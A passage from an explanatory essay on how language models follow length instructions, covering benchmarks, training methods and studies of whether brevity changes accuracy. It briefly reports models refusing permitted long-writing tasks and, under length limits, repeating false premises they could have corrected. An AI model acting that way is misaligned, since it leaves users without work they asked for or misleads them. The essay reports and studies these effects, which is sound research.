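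Jacopin also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break with one from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin takes this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies, not a refutation, because the models were far smaller than Claude.

Model size isn't the whole explanation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes could predict the rhyme from the line break in three larger models, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Patching the hidden state there changed the rhyme only in Gemma, so the experiment gave no sign that the other two models used the information from that position.

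A rhyme is also easier to find inside a model than a short answer, because it is a particular word in a particular place. "Be brief" doesn't specify the last word, so a model could follow it by wording the answer compactly and becoming more likely to stop as it goes on, without representing the ending at all. The poetry results show that some models can prepare for a later word, which matters for whether instruction following is only learned conditional behaviour, but they don't show that models prepare for a length.

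DiffusionGemma, the diffusion model from the first section, does settle the approximate length of its answer early. Unlike in a next-token model, every position can take in information from positions on both sides. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* uses the probabilities of end-of-sequence padding after each pass to calculate an expected length:

E[L] = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

pᵢ is the probability of padding at position i. If the padding probabilities at six positions were 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the expected length would be 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 3.5 tokens. When the researchers varied how many sentences they asked for in an explanation of photosynthesis, the estimate after one pass came close to the final length each time. A couple of passes later it was almost exact.

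The length estimate can be read without training a probe, because the padding probabilities are part of the model's own output. Each pass feeds its output into the next, so the estimate is available to the network while it is still choosing the words. The researchers tried only one family of prompts, though, and they didn't alter the padding to see whether the words would change to fit. A left-to-right model doesn't output an estimate of the full length, so finding one requires looking in its hidden states.

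## How exactly do models keep to a requested length?

A model can follow "be brief" by shifting its answer towards shorter text, and most readers will accept three sentences or five. To follow "answer in exactly 50 words", it has to finish a complete answer on the 50th word, which requires something like a running count. Recent models usually stay just under a limit of 50 or 100 words, but they often miss an exact count by a word or so.

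### Why exact counts are difficult

Users usually measure length in words, but models write in tokens, and the number of tokens per word varies. At 1.3 tokens per word, 130 tokens make 100 words. In a passage full of names and technical terms that uses 1.6 tokens per word, they make about 81. Probes can read the number of tokens written so far from a model's hidden states, but to count words, the model must also track which tokens start a new word.

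A model that counts words perfectly can still miss the requested length, because a sentence may not end there. If every sentence has 20 words and the model stops at the sentence end nearest the target, it can miss by up to 10 words and misses by 5 on average. To do better, it has to fit the last sentence to the remaining space.

Models therefore meet a length requirement much more often when it allows some leeway. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 short factual or explanatory requests and asked for exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They also tested six of the models on a version that accepted anything from 8 to 12 words. Those six met the exact count about 47% of the time and the range 89% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 58% to 100%.

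Half the answers from the eleven models in the main analysis had the wrong number of words, but most of the misses were small, and the average error was 0.7 words. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 82% of its answers at exactly the requested length. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, reached 63%, and Mistral Small reached 25%. Part of the difficulty is that the obvious answer may have the wrong length. "The capital of France is Paris." has six words, and GPT-4o mini gave that answer when the target was five.

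### The LIFEBench scores of 2025

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on a much wider range of lengths. They collected 360 tasks in English and Chinese, covering questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing. They combined each task with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters in Chinese), and three kinds of instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), to make 10,800 prompts.

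For an answer of length L and a requested length c, the deviation is d = (L − c)/c. The score for an exact request is then

score = 100 × e^(5d) if the answer is too short, and 100 × e^(−2d) otherwise

With a target of 100 words, a 90-word answer scores 61 and a 110-word answer scores 82. The researchers penalised short answers more heavily because a user can always delete extra text. A user who wants brevity might prefer the opposite weighting.

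When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60 on average. OpenAI's o3-mini led with 75.4, followed by the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 61.3. Upper limits were much easier, with 19 models scoring above 90. Very long targets were the hardest. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored more than 40, and some models stopped early or refused the task.

Reasoning let models check the length of their answers. In its reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a draft, counted the words and revised it if the count was wrong. This worked only partly for short targets and failed for long ones.

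### Newer models and word limits

All the LIFEBench models date from May 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) tested eight models in July and August 2026, including several released that year. It asked them 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with five different word limits and with no limit. The table gives the average response length in words for four of the limits.

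| Model | Limit 50 | Limit 100 | Limit 200 | Limit 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 94 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 96 | 190 | 732 | 441 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 92 | 185 | 504 | 268 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 92 | 168 | 587 | 382 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43 | 86 | 163 | 571 | 373 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 88 | 146 | 612 | 393 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41 | 83 | 143 | 442 | 317 |
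| Grok 4 | 36 | 63 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

Every average is below its limit, and most are close to it when the limit is 50 or 100 words, though individual answers may still have gone over. Grok 4 stayed furthest below its limit, writing about half the words allowed when the limit was 200.

Unlike a request for brevity, the 1,000-word limit made answers longer. Every model wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much with it as with no limit, so a limit does more than rule out longer answers. In the Bayesian account of prompting, the number is evidence about what kind of text comes next, and people rarely set a limit of 1,000 words when they expect 300. A user who wants a short answer should name a short length, because a generous limit may lengthen the answer.

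### Feeding the count back to the model

Models are poor at measuring the length of text they have written. LIFEBench asked models to end their answers with a word count, and the counts were often wrong. GLM-4-9B-Chat tended to report the number in the instruction, whatever the real length. That is a reasonable prediction for a model that can't count the words, since a text written to a set length normally has that length.

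In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 summaries of US government reports that three open models had written to targets of 100 to 400 tokens. They then showed each summary to the model that had written it and asked how long it was. The models' errors grew as the summaries got longer. Llama-3.1-8B judged length better in words than in tokens, and it also kept to word targets better than to token targets.

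One solution is to have a program count for the model. The program pauses the writing at the end of each sentence, inserts the number of words, tokens or sentences so far, and lets the model continue. The prompt explains what the inserted numbers mean. Since the running total and the requested length are both in the context, the model can compare them without having to work out the total from its hidden states.

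The table shows results for summaries of government reports with targets of 100 to 400 words.

| Model | Average error without feedback | Average error with feedback | Within 10 words without feedback | Within 10 words with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71 words | 32 words | 8% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 words | 21 words | 6% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 words | 16 words | 14% | 43% |

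An AI judge rated the summaries only slightly lower with feedback. The method was less reliable with token targets, where Qwen3-4B's average error rose from 58 tokens to 61. On general questions, the models sometimes hit the target but gave worse answers. Xiao and colleagues corrected this by training the models on answers that already contained the counts.

### LARFT: training a model to count its own words

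Several of the LIFEBench researchers later tried to build the counting into the model. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, used reinforcement learning with almost the same length reward as Singhal and colleagues, but took the target c from each prompt:

reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c|/c)

When the request is for 100 words, an answer of either 70 or 130 words gets a reward of 0.7. An answer of 200 words or more gets zero.

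The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely, even if they are far from the requested length. If the four answers to a request for 100 words have 160, 170, 180 and 190 words, the first gets a reward of only 0.4, but training still makes it more likely because that is above the group's average.

LARFT therefore adds a second task. It takes the answers the model has just written, appends a request to count the words, and trains the model to predict the correct number. Even an answer of the wrong length has a correct word count, so every answer becomes a usable example. The counting task's weight is highest at the start of training and gradually falls to zero.

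The researchers trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 8,732 prompts, with target lengths from 10 to 4,000 words. They report an average gain of 20.92 points on three length benchmarks. That average is hard to interpret because it combines gains on two 100-point scores with a reduction in absolute length error. The LIFEBench results are clearer. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 53.8 to 80.6, and its average deviation from the target length fell from 31% to 11%. Training with the length reward alone raised the score to 70.9.

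Ordinary instruction tuning on the same kind of data lowered the model's score to 30.1. The researchers suggest this is partly because such training includes no examples of responses that are the wrong length.

On four tests of general ability, the models lost an average of 1.45 points. The loss was larger on school maths, where Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.5% to 74.5%. The length reward caused a similar drop without the counting task, so the counting task probably wasn't responsible.

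Models trained only on the counting task followed length instructions about as well as before. When the researchers then added the length reward, these models scored an average of 3.9 points higher than models trained with the reward alone. Training both abilities together added about another 3 points.

The researchers also used probes to predict the final length of an answer from hidden states at its first token. The predictions were more accurate for the LARFT model than for the others, which the researchers interpret as better planning. But the same result could occur if the LARFT model just keeps more closely to the length requested in its prompt, because a probe could then predict the answer's length by recovering that number from the hidden states.

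### The Length Value Model

Another approach leaves the writing model unchanged and adds a second one that estimates how much text is still to come. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, call theirs LenVM. Remaining lengths can range from a few tokens to tens of thousands, so LenVM predicts a value between −1 and 0 instead:

value = −(1 − γⁿ)

Here n is the number of tokens left and γ is a constant just below one. The researchers used γ = 0.997 for the Qwen2.5 models, which gives a value of −0.03 with 10 tokens left, −0.26 with 100 and −0.78 with 500. Any finished answer can be used as training data, because the number of tokens left is known at every position.

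To reach an exact length, the program takes the 15 most probable next tokens and uses LenVM to estimate the value after each one. It then picks the token whose value best matches the remaining budget. Suppose, with invented values, that 100 tokens remain, so the target value is −0.26. If "Another" would lead to −0.70 and "Overall" to −0.24, the program picks "Overall", so LenVM can steer the answer towards a conclusion long before it stops.

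The researchers tested this on a version of LIFEBench that sets lengths in tokens, from 32 to 1,024. LenVM raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on requests for an exact length from 30.9 to 64.8 and cut its average deviation from 71% to 44%. A method that revises the whole answer up to eight times reduced the deviation to 14%, and adding LenVM to that method reduced it to 6%. In the researchers' setup, generation took 1.9 times as long with LenVM, even though the program skipped LenVM at steps where the next token was fairly certain.

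Commercial models did badly on the same test. On exact requests, GPT-5.4 scored 37.4, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3. Reasoning raised the first two scores to 47.8 and 53.2. These models almost always met a minimum length but often exceeded a maximum, so most of their errors came from writing too much. The scores aren't comparable with those from the original LIFEBench because this test measures length in tokens, a different unit. People rarely ask for a text of a certain number of tokens, so models may have learned little about what such a request means.

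### What weakens a length instruction?

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often models meet a requested length. When Zhan and colleagues told nine models to "Answer using exactly N words", with a number in place of N, the models met the target 54.9% of the time. The rate fell to 36.7% when the sentence began with "The total number of words" and gave the number at the end, and to 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". The effect of each wording also varied by model. Moving the number to the end cut Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 81% to 36%, but the "avoid" version barely changed it.

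Models can miss a requested length even when people find the instruction clear. Five people all understood "Your answer should have no length other than N words" as a request for exactly N words, but this wording lowered the models' success rate by 12 points. When told "Use no word count except 5", GPT-5.5 answered a question about the symbol for gold with "Au", though it had given a correct five-word sentence when the request was phrased positively.

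A length instruction can also conflict with a request for thorough content. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave models ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and asked for a planning brief that covered twelve steps. The prompt limited the brief to 3,000 words. Software cut off anything beyond that before grading, but the researchers recorded the full lengths.

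| Model | Average words | Briefs over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

(Claude Fable 5.1's average includes nine briefs that a content filter ended early.) The two requests did conflict. Without the limit, a brief's score correlated much more strongly with its length, so a model that wrote more was likely to satisfy more of the graders' requirements. But the researchers weren't studying this conflict and didn't test the same limit with fewer steps to cover. Some of the models might have exceeded 3,000 words even then.

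The developer's system prompt may ask for concise answers while the user asks for a detailed explanation. How the model responds depends on how it was trained to handle such conflicts. The tests above don't measure this, because Zhan and colleagues used no system prompt and LIFEBench states the task and its length together.

An instruction might also lose influence in a long conversation. LIFEBench provides some indirect evidence. It shortened texts to three sizes and asked models to continue them at a set length. In 21 of the 26 models, scores fell markedly, by up to 13.6 points, as the input grew from under 1,000 words to over 5,000. LIFEBench prompts state the length after the input text, so distance from the instruction probably didn't cause the drop. In a conversation, a request to be brief may be thousands of tokens back, which could make models follow it even less closely.

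The model's own replies can also weaken the request. In the earlier example of terse and other writers, "be brief" raised the probability of a terse writer to 88%. Other writers are nine times as likely as terse ones to give a long reply, so one long reply lowers that probability to 45%, and the chance that the next reply is short falls from 81% to 46%. Repeating the instruction after a long reply adds new evidence for a terse writer and puts the request close to the next answer.

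### Written instructions and verbosity settings

Some model developers offer a separate setting for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes a verbosity parameter that can be set to low, medium (the default) or high, and advises programmers to change this parameter while keeping their prompts the same. The guide says the setting "hints" at the desired length, while *Class ResponseTextConfig*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, says it "constrains" verbosity. Neither guarantees a particular number of words.

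Verbosity is a separate setting from reasoning effort, which affects how many tokens a model uses for reasoning, according to OpenAI's developer reference. A model set to low verbosity can therefore give a short answer after long and expensive reasoning.

A setting is convenient when a developer wants the same style across a whole application. A written instruction can be more specific, such as "use 50 words" or "answer in one sentence unless the question involves code", and a user can change it from one message to the next. Unlike a cap on tokens, neither guarantees a maximum length.

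The verbosity setting may itself work as a written instruction, influencing the answer in the same way as "be brief". In *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5.1 receives the setting as a line of text that gives the desired verbosity on a scale from 1 to 10. Low, medium and high become 1, 2 and 5. This is a user's observation, not OpenAI's account.

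The same user reports that OpenAI also adds a fixed request to be concise, which developers must override to get longer answers. If someone types "explain in detail" into an application built on the model, that instruction could then conflict with two hidden requests for brevity.

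## Does asking for a short answer change what the model says?

An instruction to be brief can change whether an answer is right as well as how long it is. A model uses the text it has already written to work out what comes next, so a shorter answer may leave out steps the model needed. A short answer may also leave no room to correct a mistaken assumption in the question.

### Written text as working memory

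*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains the first reason with an analogy. A person is solving a problem in a room with a whiteboard, but loses their memory every ten seconds. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. To make progress, they would have to write down intermediate results to use after the next reset.

A language model has a similar limit. It has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so much computation before producing each token, and only the text carries over to the next step. Software usually stores the keys and values from earlier positions to save time, but the network could recompute them from the text.

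To multiply 37 by 46, a model can write that 37 × 6 is 222 and 37 × 40 is 1,480, then add the two numbers. If it has to give the answer at once, it must do all of this in a single pass through its layers.

The working can be short. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that models did no worse when researchers removed the reasoning tokens that held no intermediate results, but that changing a stored result could change the final output. The brief answer "222 + 1,480 = 1,702" includes both intermediate results, which "1,702" alone leaves out.

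Extra tokens can help even when they contain no reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems without writing any working. It got 45% right, and 51% when filler such as "1 2 3" came before the answer. The network computes hidden states for the filler too, and it can probably use that extra computation when it answers.

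Many recent models write separate reasoning before they answer. The reasoning serves as the working memory, and the model can copy the result into a short reply. For the multiplication, the two products would appear in the reasoning and only "1,702" in the reply. "Be brief" should therefore have little effect on such a model's accuracy on problems like this, as long as it shortens only the reply.

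Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two incidents in 2026 in which a model lost some of its reasoning. In March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium. In its own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results in much less time, but users found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change about five weeks later. Also in March, the company introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

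### Phare: short answers to misleading questions

The best-known evidence for the second reason comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. *Phare* turns satirical articles and ironic forum posts in English, French and Spanish into serious-sounding questions. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the elections. No country had such a plan, but one answer named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two governments.

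Asking for brevity reduced resistance to misinformation by up to 20%, and the effect was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models. Each model answered about 430 prompts with a neutral system prompt or none, and about 446 with a request for a short answer, such as "in a concise manner" or "in a few words". Three of the tested models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged all the answers by majority vote.

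| Developer | Significant effect | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Qwen 2.5 Max |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet | – |
| DeepSeek | V3 (0324 version) | V3 (original) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
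| xAI | Grok 2 | – |

These are all old models by now, and the researchers deliberately left out reasoning models.

In the company blog post *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) suggests that a good rebuttal needs more words than a brief answer allows, so the model has to choose between making something up and seeming unhelpful. But the instructions for Phare's judges allowed an answer to pass if it only denied that the event had happened, and a denial can be as short as "There is no such plan."

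A model told to be brief may leave out a correction even when it has room for one, because short answers to a "which country" question are usually names of countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with no instruction about length corrects the premise in 70% of its answers and names a country in the other 30%. Corrections tend to come with an explanation, so only one in ten is short, while half of the answers that name a country are short. Only about 32% of the short answers would then correct the premise.

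| Answer | Short | Long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the premise | 7% | 63% | 70% |
| Names a country | 15% | 15% | 30% |

If "be brief" simply restricted the model to its usual short answers, only 7 in every 22 answers (32%) would correct the premise. Cutting the long answers off after one sentence would instead leave the correction in 70% of answers, as long as it came first.

### Newer models and false premises

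For *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues wrote 300 requests that each contained a false claim. One request was for the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", though the car launched in 2012. They added one instruction at a time to the requests and counted the answers that treated the claim as fact.

| Model | Request alone | With a request for brevity | With a length limit |
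|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 2.3% | 17.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0% | 6.0% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3% | 11.3% | 24.7% |

The effect that Phare found persists in some newer models, but it was much weaker with a plain request for brevity than with a stated length limit. The plain request added 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 8.9 for the limit. Two of the six models hardly responded to either.

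If lack of room were the cause, a generous limit would do less harm than a tight one. Chen and colleagues tested this with limits from 50 to 3,000 words, this time hinting in every prompt that the user wanted no extra commentary.

| Limit | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 18.3% | 28.0% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| 500 words | 19.3% | 27.7% | 29.0% | 35.0% |
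| 3,000 words | 11.7% | 19.6% | 39.5% | 42.3% |
| None | 11.3% | 14.0% | 14.7% | 29.7% |

For GPT-5.1, the 3,000-word limit made almost no difference, which fits the lack-of-room explanation. For Gemini and DeepSeek, it did more harm than the 50-word limit, even though 3,000 words leaves plenty of room to correct a date. A word limit may make the request look like a writing assignment, and articles written to a set length don't usually open by disputing their topic.

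Asking for no caveats reduced accuracy much more than asking for few words. When the prompt combined a 50-word limit with an instruction to state everything as fact, without disclaimers, GPT-5.1 accepted 90% of the false claims. People who want a quick answer often ask for both.

The models could usually have corrected the false claims. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of them when given the claims without added context. Chen and colleagues also took 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, corrected when they appeared alone but accepted as part of a larger task. The model assigned the false words about the same probability in both cases. Adding a vector for "correction" to its hidden states made it correct 58% of these claims. In a smaller comparison, it corrected 50% with this vector and 10% with a random one. The larger task contained more than a length limit, so this isn't direct evidence about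 brevity, but it suggests that a model that fails to correct a claim doesn't necessarily lack the relevant knowledge.

### Does reasoning protect against false premises?

Separate reasoning lets a model check a premise even when its reply must be short, but it helps less than one might expect. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) asked models about some 13,000 claims, with wording that ranged from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. They ran the same models with more and less reasoning. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2–11%, but the models still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. GPT-5 Mini responded correctly to 68.3% of false claims with medium reasoning and 63.3% with minimal reasoning.

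Sathyanathan and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 240 answers that supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model had expressed some doubt. It usually went on to make small factual errors while gathering evidence, and later steps built on those errors.

Giskard reached a similar conclusion when it added reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to its benchmark. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better at debunking claims users stated openly, but no better at handling leading questions and subtle false premises. Neither comparison isolates the effect of asking for brevity, so we don't know how far reasoning offsets it.

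Asking for brevity probably does little harm overall for most users. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that most real questions have true premises, and that false premises are far more common in many benchmarks than in the questions people actually ask. If 5% of someone's questions rested on a mistake, and brevity made the model miss 20 percentage points more of those mistakes, the person would get one extra bad answer per hundred questions. The harm would be greater in a service whose users are likely to be misinformed, such as one that answers questions about health rumours.

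### Problems on which brevity helped

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, April 2026) found a large effect in the opposite direction. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in maths, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with 70 billion or more.

Hakim suspected that the large models introduced errors by writing too much. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small models and four large ones, from Qwen2.5-32B to Llama-3.1-405B, with three kinds of prompt. The control prompt didn't mention length. The brief prompt asked for under 50 words on maths, at most 10 words on reading, and a letter with a one-sentence explanation on multiple-choice questions. The direct prompt asked for the answer alone.

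| Prompt | Small models correct | Large models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% |
| Direct | 69.5% | 61.7% |

The brief prompt shortened the large models' answers by 60% and the small models' by only 15%, which may be one reason it affected the large models' accuracy so much more. Both groups did worse with the direct prompt than with the brief one, as the working-memory account predicts. The small models lost nearly 12 points when they could no longer write any working.

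The benefit also depended on the kind of problem. The next table shows the small models' lead in percentage points, which is negative where the large models did better.

| Benchmark | Problems | Lead with control prompt | Lead with brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and maths) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
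| BoolQ (reading) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

On BoolQ, where a model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, brevity didn't narrow the gap. Hakim suggests that the longer answers helped because these questions require combining information from several sentences.

The two reversals in the study's title rest on 13 and 11 problems. Hakim's selection method also made some improvement likely even if length had no effect. Hakim selected all 115 problems by looking for ones that large models had failed with the standard prompt, and almost any change of wording gives a model another chance at a problem it has failed. A reworded prompt with no length limit would have shown how much improvement came from rewording alone.

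Besides asking for brevity, the brief prompt told the models to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, which the control prompt did not. The scoring program counted an answer as wrong if it couldn't find a choice in it, so the brief prompt may have helped partly by making the choice easier to find. A manual check of 200 answers found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. If the large models' control answers were no harder to read than the rest, this limits how much of the improvement misreading can explain.

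The experiment also doesn't show that brevity makes large models more accurate in general. A gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of problems adds only 2 points overall. Hakim didn't test the brief prompt on the other 92.3%, where a loss of 2.2 points would cancel that gain.

These results are compatible with Phare's. The benchmark problems all have a correct answer that fits in a few words, and a model that gives it quickly has fewer chances to make a mistake. For Phare's misleading questions, the obvious short answer is false. "Be brief" steers the model toward what it tends to write in short answers to that kind of question, which may be more or less accurate than its long answers.

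### The Claude Code length rule

Developers can easily miss the downside of a length instruction, as Anthropic did in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote a lot, which Anthropic says made it smarter on hard problems but also used more tokens. The company therefore added a rule to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and 100 words in a final reply unless the task required more detail.

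Anthropic released the length rule with Opus 4.7 on April 16, after several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, so the company was already investigating. It removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to see what each line did. One evaluation showed that the length rule caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the rule on April 20.

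A 3% drop on one evaluation is small, and Anthropic said the rule hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. The rule also can't explain complaints from before April 16, which fit better with the lower reasoning effort and the bug that deleted earlier reasoning.

Anthropic didn't explain why the rule did harm. The 25-word limit on text between tool calls is one plausible cause, because the model can use that text to note what it has found and what to try next. Unlike the limit on final replies, it made no exception for tasks that needed more detail. But Opus could also keep notes in its separate reasoning, so having less room for them between tool calls may not fully explain the harm.

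The Claude Code team later moved away from this kind of rule. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team member Cat Wu recalls finding instructions in the system prompt that were right about 90% of the time. Because the model receives the prompt every time, such an instruction can mislead it in the remaining 10%. By July, the team had cut the system prompt by 80% for its newest models and kept the full version for older ones.

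### When does brevity cost nothing?

An instruction such as "be brief" conditions the whole answer from the first token. The model never writes a full answer to cut down, so the instruction can't filter out only what the reader doesn't need, as an editor can by cutting an anecdote from a finished article and keeping a correction. A developer who wants a filter can have the model write a full answer first and then ask for a summary, though this means generating both.

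Asking for a short answer should not make the model less accurate when the question's premise is true and the answer takes no intermediate steps, as with "What is the capital of France?" It also should not reduce accuracy on harder questions if the model works through them in separate reasoning, or if the short answer still includes the intermediate results the model needs.

Shortening an answer can make it more accurate if the omitted text would have been unreliable. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained a model to avoid false statements. When the model wrote biographies, the number of claims in each fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The share of correct claims therefore rose from 29% to 63%. However, that training rewarded accuracy, and "be brief" doesn't instruct a model to drop its least certain claims.

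Short answers also have an advantage when a model answers from documents that the software supplies. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared prompts asking for one short sentence, an ordinary answer and a detailed answer on 50 questions. Longer answers were less faithful to the documents, but the link was strong on only one set of questions (a correlation of −0.56) and too weak on the other two to rule out chance.

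Asking for a short answer may slightly reduce accuracy on more open tasks. *BenchOverflow* (2026), a study of prompts that cause models to write far too much, found that a reminder to be concise shortened the output but also reduced the share of fully correct answers.

If a question might contain a mistake, the user can ask for a short answer and also ask the model to point out any errors. This doesn't always work. When Chen and colleagues added an instruction to check facts, Qwen3.5-9B went from correcting none of the 134 difficult claims to correcting 20.5% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did not improve.

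## Is following an instruction only learned conditional behaviour?

A model can keep to a 50-word limit while repeating a false date that it would have corrected elsewhere. A person who did this would seem to have followed the request literally without understanding what the asker needed. Someone might therefore conclude that the model doesn't really follow instructions and has only learned which kinds of text go with which words.

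Following an instruction can fairly be called learned conditional behaviour, because training gave the model different next-token probabilities for contexts with and without "be brief". But that term describes only how outputs depend on inputs, not how the model computes them. For example, one program might look up products in a table of all pairs of numbers up to 100, while another multiplies. Both give the same outputs for those pairs, so telling them apart requires trying a new pair, such as 137 and 46, or reading the code.

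The dispute is over whether following an instruction is only learned conditional behaviour or also involves understanding. Learned conditional behaviour does not rule out understanding. A child who has learned to keep it short when a parent is in a hurry also shows such behaviour, and nobody concludes that the child understands nothing.

### Four accounts of a short answer

The best-known sceptics are Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper. Someone who types "be brief" has a reason, and a human reader tries to work out what the writer wants. A model trained on text has only the words to learn from, and it learns which sequences tend to follow which others. On this account, its reply has meaning only because a person reads it. Such a model could still write very good replies, since human text is full of patterns. But an instruction's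 effect should depend more on familiar cues in its wording than on what it means. An unusual phrasing of the same request might fail, and a phrasing that contains the usual cue but asks for the opposite might still shorten the answer.

Other researchers say that the model simulates a character who does as asked. Jacob Andreas and Murray Shanahan had described models in similar terms before *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) set out Anthropic's version. To predict what people write, a base model has to learn what different people are like, so it becomes able to simulate many characters. Later training works as evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each training example shifts weight toward characters who would have given that reply to that prompt. This still leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the system prompt and the conversation narrow further. On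 this account, "be brief" works because the Assistant would comply. If this account is right, training on one kind of reply should also change unrelated replies to fit the sort of person who would write the training replies.

On another account, the model represents what the user asked for and uses that representation to choose words that lead to a suitable ending. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that good prediction requires something like this. To predict a physics professor's answer to a new question, a model would have to predict how the professor interprets the question and reasons about it. The argument is about what very accurate prediction would take, so it doesn't show how much of this any existing model does. Length probes and experiments on rhyme planning give some direct evidence. If this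 account is right, changing the internal representation should change the answer to match, even if the prompt stays the same.

The same page also argues that a model trained with reinforcement learning is no longer a predictor. ChatGPT might be able to predict that a dirty joke will end in a swear word, yet write a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing. A base model's probabilities estimate how often each token follows similar text. After RLHF, the probabilities don't match the frequencies in any existing body of text, so they are better described as a policy, a rule for choosing what to write. A policy should drift towards whatever earned reward, including text that no known writer would produce. The growth of default answers under a biased reward model fits this expectation well.

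### Where the accounts differ only in words

Prediction and policy are closer than they sound. At its optimum, RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on the reward. Bayes' rule has the same form:

probability after the evidence ∝ probability before it × strength of the evidence

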